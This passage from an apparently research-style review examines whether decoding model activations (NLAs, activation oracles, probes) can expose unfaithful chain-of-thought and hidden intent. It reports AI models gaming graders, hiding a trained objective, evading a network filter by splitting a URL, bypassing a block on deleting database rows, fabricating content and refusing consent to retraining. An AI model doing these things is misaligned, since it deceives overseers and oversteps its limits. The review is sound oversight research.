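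Their first reason is that they want to know what the model suspected while it was responding. If asked afterwards, the model can reread the whole transcript and connect clues it had not connected before. The verbalizer receives only a single activation, so they expect it to draw fewer new conclusions, though they call this speculation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reproduces results from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that in 9.8 percent of runs Opus 5 mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test. When the institute gave it pairs of transcripts, one from deployment and one a synthetic copy, and asked which was real, it answered correctly 95 percent of the time. The second figure measures what Opus 5 can work out when asked, which it may not have done during the original task. The institute also reports some evidence that models can act on awareness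 of being tested without writing it down.

Reading a single activation limits what a translator can infer, but the earlier maths experiments suggest that it can still build a plausible story from very little. An auditor can also reduce the advantage of hindsight by cutting the transcript at the point of interest and requiring an immediate answer. Anthropic let Mythos 5 reason before answering in its tests, and noted that this might overstate how suspicious the model had been earlier.

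The second reason is that a model could hide its suspicion by denying it when asked. The verbalizer should lose some reward if it omits the suspicion, but almost none if the suspicion makes up only a small part of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a model might be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into it. They accept that linear probes might also meet both their requirements.

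For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared decoding, probes and a follow-up question on the same transcripts from its automated safety audit. In answer to the follow-up question, Mythos 5 rated from 0 to 1 how likely the transcript was to be a synthetic evaluation. All three measures distinguished tests from ordinary use and gave higher scores to scenarios that another model had rated as more suspicious, but they correlated only weakly with one another. On scenarios built from real coding sessions, the probes gave scores similar to those for ordinary use, while decoding and the follow-up question gave markedly higher ones.

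Anthropic says that the three methods may capture different aspects of evaluation awareness, or that some of them may be noisy or biased. In either case, there is not yet good reason to replace asking the model with decoding. Asking takes little effort, and the model's answers agreed with decoding on the scenarios from real sessions, which is some evidence that the probes missed something there.

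### Reasoning about how to satisfy a grader

Evaluation awareness can be a passive belief, whereas writing something false to mislead a grader involves an intention. The best-known case involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. During training, the model was told to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script.

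According to akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning*, nothing else in the script referred to the variable. The blog post quotes decoded text that described the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and mentioned what "the grader" was likely to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model wrote down none of this reasoning.

The script contains both a macro and a statement that it has none, which anyone can confirm by reading it. The decoded text adds only the purpose of that statement, and the evidence for that purpose is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe no intervention on this transcript. The causal experiment they present alongside it used a different model, Opus 4.6, and the artificial task in which the prompt rewarded even numbers. A programmer who saw only the script would probably also guess that the variable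 was there to fool a checker, so this interpretation might well fail the control in which another model guesses without the activation.

IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about avoiding detection by a grader. It summarizes Anthropic's findings, so it isn't independent evidence for them. It adds that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic reported came from earlier versions of the model.

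#### Grader awareness across many training runs

Anthropic later gathered stronger evidence of this kind from a version of Mythos 5 other than the final one. It compared two sets of coding environments used in training. The tasks and scoring in one set gave the model more opportunity to raise its reward by exploiting a language-model grader. Anthropic decoded the activations at 50 random tokens per transcript, and a Claude model judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. The Claude model then used the context to classify that awareness as nominal (the model merely represented a grader's existence) or exploitative (the model was considering how the grader would interpret its actions).

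Both kinds were more common in the higher-risk environments, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there. Most of it never appeared in the model's text. A monitor that searched the chain of thought for references to non-existent instructions flagged far fewer transcripts, though the share it flagged also rose during training.

Anthropic checked these readings with linear probes built from pairs of sentences, such as "The Assistant is writing code" with and without a mention of grading. In the higher-risk environments, the probes responded more strongly to transcripts that decoding had flagged. Sparse autoencoders could not measure grader awareness. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoders lacked suitable features or that its procedure for interpreting features was inadequate.

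Steering gave some evidence that these internal representations affect behaviour. When Anthropic steered the model away from grader awareness, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the instructions. Its reward for such behaviour also fell, but the substance of its solutions changed little.

This supports the claim that the model represents graders and that these representations influence how it presents its work. It doesn't show that a particular decoded sentence about a grader is accurate. Grader awareness also only partly caused the three habits. When Anthropic made the training prompts resemble ordinary use, the habits became less common but decoded grader awareness fell only modestly.

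### A model trained to hide its objective

Decoded text is hard to score because an auditor rarely knows what a model is hiding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem by auditing the model, mentioned earlier, that had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers are scored. Its developers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

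The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know about the original experiment. It could question the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To win, it had to discover the odd habits and also establish in its report that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models.

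According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of runs with an NLA and in less than 3 percent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and decoded the response. The decoded text then described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

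The NLA helped the auditor connect odd habits to a common cause, but did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. It gave no benefit to auditors who could search only the first stage of training data, which contained the invented documents. Those auditors did well with search alone. The grading rubric may also have affected the results. The researchers added a clause to credit evidence from model internals, because the earlier rubric had undervalued it, and tuned the new version against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

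The researchers trained the NLA on generic text, but its verbalizer was a copy of the model under audit, so it already had some knowledge of the fictional study. In their interpretation, NLA training brought out this latent knowledge. The verbalizer may therefore have mentioned the study because of its own knowledge rather than because of the activations. This matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know what the model was using at a particular point, but hardly at all to one who wants to know what the model has learned, since the verbalizer and the model share that knowledge. One test would be to give this verbalizer activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku and see whether it still mentioned the study. The earlier finding that NLAs at different layers produced different descriptions of this model suggests that the activations made some difference.

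Hiding an objective in answers resembles hiding it in a chain of thought, because in both cases something shapes the text without being disclosed in it. But the audited model learned to conceal its objective through deliberate training, and the objective affected its answers to many kinds of request, so the auditor could keep asking questions until it surfaced. An omission from a chain of thought may occur in only one transcript, because of a cue that matters nowhere else. The audit also never compared decoded text with written reasoning. Its success rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often decoding would expose unfaithful reasoning.

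### Searching for mismatches in newer models

Anthropic has since begun to look for mismatches directly. In its February 2026 assessment of Opus 4.6, it experimented with activation oracles and other interpretability methods. By June, it was using an NLA in an automated search. Probes ran on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's later training and flagged concerning ones. A Claude-based investigator then decoded activations from these transcripts and from misaligned ones found in other ways. It was told to look for inconsistencies between the decoded text and the model's stated reasoning. Anthropic ran a similar search on Opus 5 in July, mostly using activations from an early version of the model.

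Some of the cases it published are:

| What happened | What the model wrote | What the decoded text described |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 tried to fetch a web page despite a ban on direct internet access | It was checking whether the network was reachable | A trick to get the address past a filter |
| Mythos 5 described an image that was missing from the prompt | A detailed account of the image | Fabrication |
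| Mythos 5 stopped an exhaustive search after one tool call | No relevant papers existed | A token budget about to run out |
| Mythos 5 worked with a writer who swore at it | The criticisms were legitimate | A manipulative and abusive user |
| Opus 5 counted one receipt twice in an expense audit | It would include both charges and note the overlap | A grader who might be lenient |
| Opus 5 got round a block on deleting database rows | It could use a workaround or hand the task back | A user who had already approved |

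The first case has the best support because the model's actions are consistent with the decoded text. Mythos 5 had split the web address into fragments in its command, which makes little sense as a test of the connection but would help evade a filter. In the expense audit, the final report gave the double-counted total without the promised note. A reader could catch that discrepancy without any decoding, but the decoded text offers a possible reason for it.

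The token budget and user approval cases are harder to interpret because the transcript contradicts the decoded text. Mythos 5 had 2.43 million tokens left, and nobody had approved the deletion. A fact-checker would count such claims about an ordinary text as confabulations by the NLA, but Anthropic suggests that here the false belief may have been the model's own. The decoded text would be the same under either explanation. For the token budget, an auditor could rerun the task with a clear reminder that plenty of tokens remained. If Mythos 5 then searched for longer, that would support Anthropic's interpretation.

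Some mismatches may reflect the subject of the conversation. In one simulated session, Mythos 5 refused to consent to retraining but calmly ruled out sabotage, while the decoded text described it as weighing sabotage. The conversation was about the model's autonomy and its objections to retraining, and Anthropic warns that an NLA could pick up these associations even if the model had not adopted them. Similarly, the text decoded while Opus 5 wrote notes for its future sessions used the term "self-preservation" to describe the notes, but did not express any wish to survive. Anthropic does not consider this concerning in itself.

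The paper is more cautious about NLA readings in general than some of its individual descriptions suggest. It says that the readings on their own show that a model associates its situation with a concept, but do not establish that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

These searches can't show how common such mismatches are. The investigator received transcripts that already looked suspicious and instructions to find inconsistencies, which a capable language model will probably find in almost any long transcript. The verbalizer and the investigator were also both Claude models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post criticizing an earlier assessment, warns that agreement among evaluators from one model family may reflect shared assumptions. An investigator from another developer, given both suspicious and ordinary transcripts without knowing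 which were which, would provide a better estimate of the false-alarm rate.

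## Tests on reasoning that hides what settled the answer

An experimenter can score the check on transcripts where it is clear what settled the answer and the chain of thought leaves it out. Hint experiments produce such transcripts when a hint changes the model's answer and the model doesn't mention it. The experimenter then decodes activations from the reasoning and counts how often they reveal the hint's influence. Activation oracles have mostly done badly on such tests, but small probes trained for the purpose have done better, so the activations contained at least some of the information.

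Many of these tests measure AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfaithful case higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Three tasks that text inversion cannot solve

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3. For these experiments they decoded activations from layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. They designed three tasks that an oracle could not solve by text inversion (recovering the words near an activation). They report in the abstract of the conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, that the oracles were "at or near chance on all three".

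In the arithmetic task, Qwen answered a problem without writing any reasoning, and the oracle had to name the number Qwen was about to produce. The oracle received activations from either the whole prompt or only the marker tokens that open the assistant's turn. It kept answering "10" or "12", whether the correct answer was −8,369, 909 or 138. Jakkli and colleagues note that they looked only at the oracle's top answer, so the right number may have ranked high among its alternatives. Qwen may also not have worked out the harder sums by its middle layer, in which case there was no answer to decode. But the oracle gave the same numbers even for 1 + 1, which Qwen had probably worked out by that layer.

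The task closest to the piano tuner example used Scruples, a dataset of everyday ethical dilemmas. The researchers picked about 200 prompts on which Qwen reliably switched from answer A to answer B when they added a hint about the user's preference. Qwen's chain of thought then argued for B without mentioning the user. The test set had 10 prompts with the hint and 10 without. The researchers decoded activations at every fifth token of the reasoning and at several other places, and asked questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

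The oracle showed little signal at most positions. It reached an AUC of 0.60 when given the activations from Qwen's whole response (the post's summary gives 0.55). It predicted whether Qwen would answer A or B with an AUC of 0.55 when given the tokens just before the response. But the test used only twenty prompts. If each supplied one response, the 95 percent interval around 0.60 runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.85, so the oracle could be useless or fairly good.

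The missing-information task is better controlled. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one with a key fact withheld. For example, a complete problem might give a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete one gives only the floor area. They then found 54 phrases in Qwen's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that don't reveal whether anything is missing. In one condition, they inserted the phrase from the complete version into Qwen's reasoning about the incomplete one. The oracle then received activations for the same words, but those activations had been computed in a different context.

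| Problem Qwen was solving | Words at the decoded tokens | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Qwen's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | Qwen's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

The first and last rows show that the oracle's verdict hardly depended on the problem, since it was the same in 53 of the 54 cases. The oracle also failed to identify what was missing in all 54 cases, or in all but one according to the summary. The 78 percent looks better, but Qwen was visibly confused in those transcripts, and an oracle could detect that from the words. The experiment didn't include a probe on the same activations, so it doesn't rule out that Qwen's state at those few neutral words barely reflected the gap.

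#### Vague answers and repeated keywords

Many of the oracle's answers were too vague to mark. The researchers took 77 readings from 33 chains of thought in subjects such as geometry and logic, and another model classed 49.4 percent of the answers as generic. In a typical generic answer, the oracle said the model it was reading was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any maths problem. More specific answers were often wrong. For example, while Qwen worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle said Qwen was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

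The oracle did somewhat better when asked why Qwen was about to change course in its reasoning. Across 2,300 such points, about 10 percent of its answers were both correct and specific. The researchers discarded those that a language model could also give from the preceding text, which left about 5 percent.

To find out where the oracle's remaining successes came from, the researchers took 15 cases it had got right and rewrote the earlier reasoning so that Qwen would change course for a different reason. They left the words at the decoded tokens unchanged. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 cases, and in all 8 it repeated a keyword that stood just before the decoded tokens. Text inversion would produce this pattern. The researchers acknowledge that an accurate oracle might also produce it, since the simplest way to describe a doubt is often to reuse the nearest word for it.

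A smaller experiment showed the other way an oracle can be right without reading activations. Qwen3 models have learned facts about politically sensitive topics in China that they deny or refuse to discuss. The researchers asked oracles whether a Qwen model was concealing something about three such topics. The oracles detected censorship in 5 of 9 attempts with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. They were fine-tuned copies of Qwen, so they had already learned the censored facts, and the fine-tuning seems to have made them more likely to state those facts.

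Oracles worked better on tasks close to their training. When the researchers steered Qwen very weakly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle began to mention the sea while Qwen's text still looked normal to another language model. In another test, the oracle picked the right reason for a change of course from four plausible options 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a language model that saw only the decoded tokens. That test had only 15 questions, so the gap is about three questions.

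### Rescoring and retraining the oracle

Bauer and colleagues argue that the near-chance result on sycophancy (siding with the user) comes largely from how researchers scored the oracle's answers. Oracles made from Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activations contain. On a sycophancy task that also used Scruples, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50. But when Bauer and colleagues scored the same oracle by the probability it gave to "Yes" relative to "No", the AUC was 0.83.

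Jakkli and colleagues had reported AUCs too, which makes this reply puzzling at first. The two can be reconciled if their AUC came from the oracle's written answers. A detector that only says yes or no has a single operating point, and its AUC reduces to balanced accuracy:

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of unfaithful cases flagged} + \text{share of faithful cases passed}\right)$$

An oracle that always outputs "No" flags none of the unfaithful cases and passes all the faithful ones, so it scores 0.5 even if its probabilities separate the two groups well. If that happened, the oracle's probabilities contained information that its answers did not show.

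The score of 0.83 is still not evidence that the oracle detects hidden influence. Bauer and colleagues don't report what a model reading only the text would have scored on the same task, and an oracle can paraphrase reasoning that sounds eager to please. To judge a single transcript, an auditor would also have to decide how high the probability of "Yes" must be before it counts, which requires a set of cases with known answers.

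Their main response was the retraining described earlier, on questions about reasoning that the target model had not yet written. They measured the gains on a benchmark that includes several tasks modelled on the ones the original oracles had failed. The new questions at first increased hallucinations, probably because specific claims are easier to get wrong. After that, the score for avoiding hallucinations rose steadily from 68.8 to 84.6 percent. The score for giving specific rather than generic answers improved a lot, from 0.076 to 0.205, but remains low on a scale where 0 is chance.

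One of the benchmark's tests resembles the inserted-phrase experiment. The oracle receives activations from the same tokens in different contexts, and the test checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on this test and consider it one of their cleaner improvements. Of all their gains, this one is the most relevant to unfaithful reasoning, because the oracle cannot achieve it by paraphrasing the decoded tokens.

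They also suggest sampling ten answers and trusting an answer only when most samples agree on it. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. Requiring 80 percent agreement left 19.4 percent of the cases, and the oracle was right in 94.3 percent of those. Agreement filters out random guesses but not consistent errors, so the oracle that answered "10" to every sum would probably have passed.

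In a footnote, they report training another copy of the model on the same objective but giving it the preceding text instead of the activations. It did about as well as the oracle, which may matter more than any of these scores. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and say they would not treat it as strong evidence. If the result held up across all tasks, they write, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains but would be no more useful for monitoring than a model that reads the text.

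### The CoT Hints evaluation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted CoT Hints, the evaluation mentioned earlier, from tests they had constructed so that they knew the correct answers. They ran it on oracles built from Claude Opus 4.6, having varied the number of examples in the oracles' first phase of training from 16,000 to 3 million. Each example was up to 50 tokens long. Some oracles reproduced the preceding tokens instead of answering the question, and all of these had been trained on 2 or 3 million examples.

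Later training on questions had not overridden the habit. A low score can therefore be unrelated to what the activation contains or even to how well the oracle reads it. The researchers marked the affected scores separately in their results, which they could do only because they had looked at the answers themselves.

Longer NLA training also did not reliably produce better oracles. Across the researchers' evaluations, a verbalizer trained only with the warm start sometimes made a better oracle than one that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

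These oracles also invented motives. In a related evaluation, the researchers asked an oracle about Opus's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks. In one wording, they asked whether Opus had answered that way out of ethical concern. The oracle said the answer used a brand name chosen to stick in people's minds. An auditor comparing that explanation with Opus's written reasoning would have found a mismatch created by the oracle's invention.

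### Whether the information was there to decode

When an oracle fails, either the activation lacked the information or the oracle didn't report it. A probe, which is a simple classifier, can help distinguish these cases. If it can read the property from the same activations, the information was there and the oracle failed to report it.

Jakkli and colleagues trained such a probe on their sycophancy data and got an AUC of 0.77, well above the oracle's. But they tested it on its training examples, and a probe with thousands of inputs can easily memorize a small set. Also, all the sycophantic cases had a hint in the prompt and none of the others did, so a probe could separate them by detecting the hint, whether or not the hint influenced the answer.

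#### Motivated reasoning before and after the text

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) avoid both problems. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions from four datasets, with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if it chose that option with or without the hint, and resistant if it kept a different answer.

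In both motivated and aligned responses, the prompt contains a hint and the model gives the hinted answer, so detecting the hint is not enough to tell them apart. The researchers used a keyword filter to remove chains of thought that mentioned the hint, and tested the probes on questions that were not in the training data. For comparison, they gave GPT-5-nano the full transcript, told it how the hint had been inserted, and asked whether the hint had determined the answer.

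A probe applied before the model had written a word was about as good at this as GPT-5-nano was after reading everything. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning was better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. The researchers also tested the early probe on the harder task of picking out motivated responses from all others, including those where the model would go on to resist the hint. Its AUC on this task was between 0.65 and 0.82.

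These scores show that the activations carried relevant information, but they are too low to justify acting on a single case. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger reader might have closed the gap. The early probe may partly detect how unsure the model is about a question. Because an unsure model is easier to sway, this would predict motivated reasoning even if the probe did not detect the hint's influence. The labels are also imperfect, because a model that would have chosen B without the hint can still have relied on it when it was present.

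Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had pointed to. At the end of the reasoning, the probes were right more than 86 percent of the time for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20 to 25 percent by chance. They worked even when the model had not followed the hint, so finding a hint in the activations is little evidence of whether it affected the answer. In one example, where the hint given to Qwen was an expert's opinion, the probes' accuracy was 99 percent at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95 percent near the end. An auditor who decoded only the middle of such reasoning would probably miss the hint, even with a perfect translator.

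#### Answers present before the reasoning

A model may also settle on an answer without any hint. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of two-option question. They averaged the activations at the last token before the reasoning, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". They took the difference between the two averages as a direction, then predicted the model's answer to a new question from how similar its activation was to that direction.

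| Task | AUC across the five models | Average change in accuracy when the model reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.808 to 0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | +9.7 points |

The probe predicted the model's own answer, not just the correct one. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was only 67 percent accurate on anachronisms, so a probe that tracked the correct answer would have scored much lower than 0.988 at predicting the model's answers.

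Cox and colleagues take the probes' low scores on logical deduction as a sign that the models work out those answers while writing. The table supports this only loosely. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes did better, and the model that gained most from reasoning on logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B, also had the highest probe AUC on that task.

The researchers then added the direction to the activations while the model wrote. This changed the answer more often than adding a perpendicular vector of the same length. In one case, a model that had correctly classified a sentence about Lionel Messi wrote that he plays basketball and based its argument on that. In other cases, the reasoning contained true facts but ended in a conclusion that did not follow from them. The researchers also steered the tokens of the final answer, so part of the effect may have bypassed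 the reasoning. On one model trained specifically to reason, the probes had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

#### Where the translators lose it

Neither probe study ran an activation oracle on the same activations, so the comparison is indirect. Both studies used models smaller than Qwen3-32B, and Mirtaheri and Belkin detected motivated reasoning from the last layer, whereas the oracles read a middle layer. A probe's task is also easier, because it learns a single distinction from thousands of labelled examples, while an oracle has to answer a question that may not have been in its training data.

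Bauer and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training oracles narrowly on a separate set of tasks about chains of thought. These oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. Oracles can therefore extract this sort of information when they are trained on the particular distinction, but they can't yet do it for questions they weren't trained on. The ability to answer such questions is the main reason to want a translator rather than a probe.

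*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) locates one such failure inside the oracle. It studies oracles that fine-tuning left with a blind spot for a particular concept. A probe choosing among five concepts could still identify the right one from the oracle's own activations, with accuracy well above the 20 percent expected by chance. Yet the oracle's output layer often ranked the word for that concept low. The concept was represented in the oracle but missing from its answer, so an auditor who took the omission as evidence about the target model would have been misled.

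### How researchers decide which reasoning is unfaithful

All these scores depend on labels, which researchers obtain in two main ways. They can construct cases in which they know what happened, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did in 2026 for BonaFide, a benchmark in which they know whether the model followed a hint. Or they can ask people to judge finished transcripts, as in *FaithCoT-Bench*.

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, two experts labelled over 1,000 chains of thought by four models on logic, factual, mathematical and biological questions. They looked for post-hoc reasoning and for chains with no real connection to the question or the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject. But they had first discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, so two people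 working independently would probably agree less.

*FaithCoT-Bench* acknowledges that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning directly, and uses visible signs instead. This makes its labels a poor test for activation translators. If a model follows a hint but writes a flawless derivation, the experts have no reason to label it unfaithful, so a translator that detected the hint's influence would be marked as raising a false alarm. Language models that judge the text did best of the eleven methods tested, perhaps partly because they see the same evidence as the experts. The same problem affects the detector in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which looks for discrepancies between a model's computation and its text but takes its labels from *FaithCoT-Bench*. VERITAS, a method for matching decoded content to reasoning steps,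 is also scored on benchmarks of these two kinds.

#### Correct answers and faithful reasoning

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) found in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* that the human labels are closely tied to whether the answer is right. In the released data, 69 percent of the chains labeled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. Calling every wrong answer unfaithful gave an AUC of 0.70, at least as good as any of the specialized metrics they tested. GPT-4o-mini, given the transcript but not the correct answer, reached 0.78.

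They therefore scored correct and incorrect answers separately. Among correct answers, GPT-4o-mini separated faithful from unfaithful reasoning with an AUC of 0.83, and three of the metrics scored 0.63 to 0.67. Among incorrect answers, its AUC fell to 0.68, and none of the metrics was detectably better than chance. A translator tested on these labels could score well just by detecting that the model was struggling, so its score should be split in the same way.

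#### Metrics that point the wrong way

Angdembay and colleagues report that Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in BonaFide, found below-chance AUCs for existing metrics that test whether altering the written reasoning changes the answer. An AUC below chance means that the metric tends to rate unfaithful reasoning as more faithful than faithful reasoning.

Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal with human labels. The metric they examined removes each of the $T$ steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer $a$:

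$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(a \mid C) - P(a \mid C \text{ without step } i)\right|$$

$C$ is the whole chain of thought, and a high $S$ is supposed to mean that the answer depends on the steps. The AUC of $S$ was 0.35. Two of the metrics that scored 0.63 to 0.67 on correct answers, including this one, did so only after the researchers inverted them.

They suggest that a model that has truly solved a problem can fill in a missing step. In the triangle example, a model that understands Pythagoras' theorem will still get a perimeter of 30 cm if someone deletes the line that calculates the hypotenuse. A rationalization written to reach a given answer may make sense only with every step in place. This explanation is plausible but untested. But the same result has now appeared with two kinds of label, which is a good reason not to use such metrics as the standard for judging decoded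 text.

#### Constructing cases that resemble real ones

An easy way to construct unfaithful reasoning is to tell a model to decide on its answer first and then write a justification. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on such examples from seven models, but the probes did not identify the chains of reasoning that the experts had called unfaithful. Probes trained on examples where an unmentioned hint changed the answer did identify them, but only among incorrect answers and only for some models and question sources.

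Hint-flipped answers therefore seem to share something with the unfaithful reasoning that people recognize, while reasoning faked on instruction does not seem to. Probes trained directly on the human labels were also inconsistent. They worked on incorrect answers for Llama-3.1-8B and on correct ones for Qwen-2.5-7B, and the researchers found no direction in the activations common to both situations. A translator that reveals the influence of a user's opinion may therefore not help when a model rationalizes a wrong guess, so researchers would have to test it on each case separately.

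## Matching decoded content to a particular reasoning step

To connect the user's suggestion with the estimate of piano ownership, an auditor would want to decode the suggestion at "one in eight" more often than at the other estimates, and early enough for it to have affected the number. Current translators seldom allow this, because the position where content can be decoded does not reliably show which reasoning step it belongs to.

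### Where and when content appears

A sentence such as "One in eight owns a piano" takes about seven tokens, and each token has its own activation at every layer. A model generates each token using the activations at the token before it. The activations at "in" therefore produce "eight", and those at "eight" produce the next word. An auditor who decodes an activation at "eight" is reading the model's state after it has selected the number.

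Content can also be present long before the model writes anything related to it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a simple probe could predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case where Opus 4.6 unexpectedly replied in Russian and four similar cases with other languages. They found that the decoded text kept referring to the language the model would switch to, starting well before the switch. When content persists this long, an auditor could compare it with almost any sentence and find a mismatch.

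The secret-word models are an extreme case. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the decoded text contained the secret word at 12 to 25 percent of positions in the prompt, even though the prompt itself didn't contain it. Since the word could be decoded before the reply began, finding it again at a particular sentence of the reply would give no information about that sentence.

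NLA descriptions also mix the past, the present and predictions of what comes next. The summaries Claude wrote for the warm start included patterns from earlier in the text, the very end of the text and likely continuations. One text broke off in the middle of a name, at "Annals of the Jos". Claude mentioned the arrests described earlier and the unfinished name, and predicted that the coming account of a cabinet meeting would include quoted dialogue. If an NLA trained on such summaries writes "the answer is B", the phrase could refer to something in the user's message, the model's current estimate or a sentence the model is likely to write next.

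Probes and the J-lens have a similar ambiguity. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes two things a probe might read at a given position: the model's final answer and whatever the model is about to write. If the next words are "Option B would require", a high score for B may reflect only that the model is about to write the letter B.

*NLA Thought Anchors*, a forum post, reports a small experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that shows how much the choice of token to decode matters. Decoding the last token of each maths problem rarely produced the answer. The answer appeared more often as the decoded token got closer to where the model wrote it. At the written answer itself, though, text inversion would be enough to produce it.

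#### Different layers

The choice of layer can change what an auditor finds at the same token. In the hidden-objective audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed an NLA just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a feature for reward-model bias. They tried nine prompts, some as general as "What is your hidden goal?", and decoded the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The NLA's descriptions referred to reward-model bias and sometimes named the fictional Oxford study, while an NLA at a later layer produced descriptions that mentioned only particular biases. An auditor comparing a recipe with the earlier layer's descriptions would therefore find an undisclosed motive, but the later layer's descriptions would reveal only the particular bias. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to try, but an auditor of an ordinary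 chain of thought usually won't know this.

Answers may also form in late layers. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the logit lens to track the answer's probability across layers. The probability was close to chance in early layers, rose through the middle layers and often increased sharply near the end. A translator that reads a layer two-thirds of the way through the model could therefore miss an answer that the model resolves a few layers later at the same token.

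Giving the translator activations from more layers makes such omissions less likely, but the decoded content is then harder to locate. Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA receives activations from 28 layers and a summary of all earlier positions. If its description mentions the user's suggestion, the auditor can't tell which layer the content came from, or whether it came from the current token or the prompt.

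### A written suspicion that decoding missed

In the blackmail scenario, Opus sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. This allows a rare check on matching by position, because the auditor knows at which sentence the decoded suspicion ought to appear. Yet fewer transcripts showed suspicion in the decoded text than in Opus's own words, and even descriptions decoded from tokens next to the written suspicion left it out.

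The small sample explains the lower overall rate but not why the decoded text at neighbouring tokens doesn't mention the suspicion. Opus may have formed the suspicion at an earlier token, or at a layer that the NLA didn't read, and been computing how to finish the sentence by then. The verbalizer may also have omitted the suspicion because mentioning it contributed little to reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave the relation between decoded and written awareness to future work.

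If decoded text can omit what the model is openly writing, a difference between the decoded text and the sentence beside it is not good evidence that the model was thinking of something else. An auditor could establish a baseline by collecting sentences in which a model states something plainly, decoding the tokens around them and counting how often the decoded text fails to match the sentence. A mismatch rate elsewhere would be worth investigating only if it were well above that baseline.

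### How many tokens to decode

Suppose a response has 3,000 tokens and the relevant content is present at 20 of them. If the auditor decodes 50 random tokens and treats them as independent, the chance of hitting the content at least once is:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{20}{3000}\right)^{50} \approx 0.28$$

Even with a translator that always reported what was there, the auditor would find the content only 28 percent of the time. If the translator mentioned the content at only a quarter of the tokens that carried it, the rate would drop to 8 percent.

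Decoding more tokens helps, but it also gives the translator more opportunities to mention the content when it is absent. The table shows both effects, again assuming independence:

| Random tokens decoded | Chance of hitting the content | False alarm if 0.1% of readings are wrong | False alarm if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28% | 5% | 39% |
| 150 | 63% | 14% | 78% |
| 345 | 90% | 29% | 97% |

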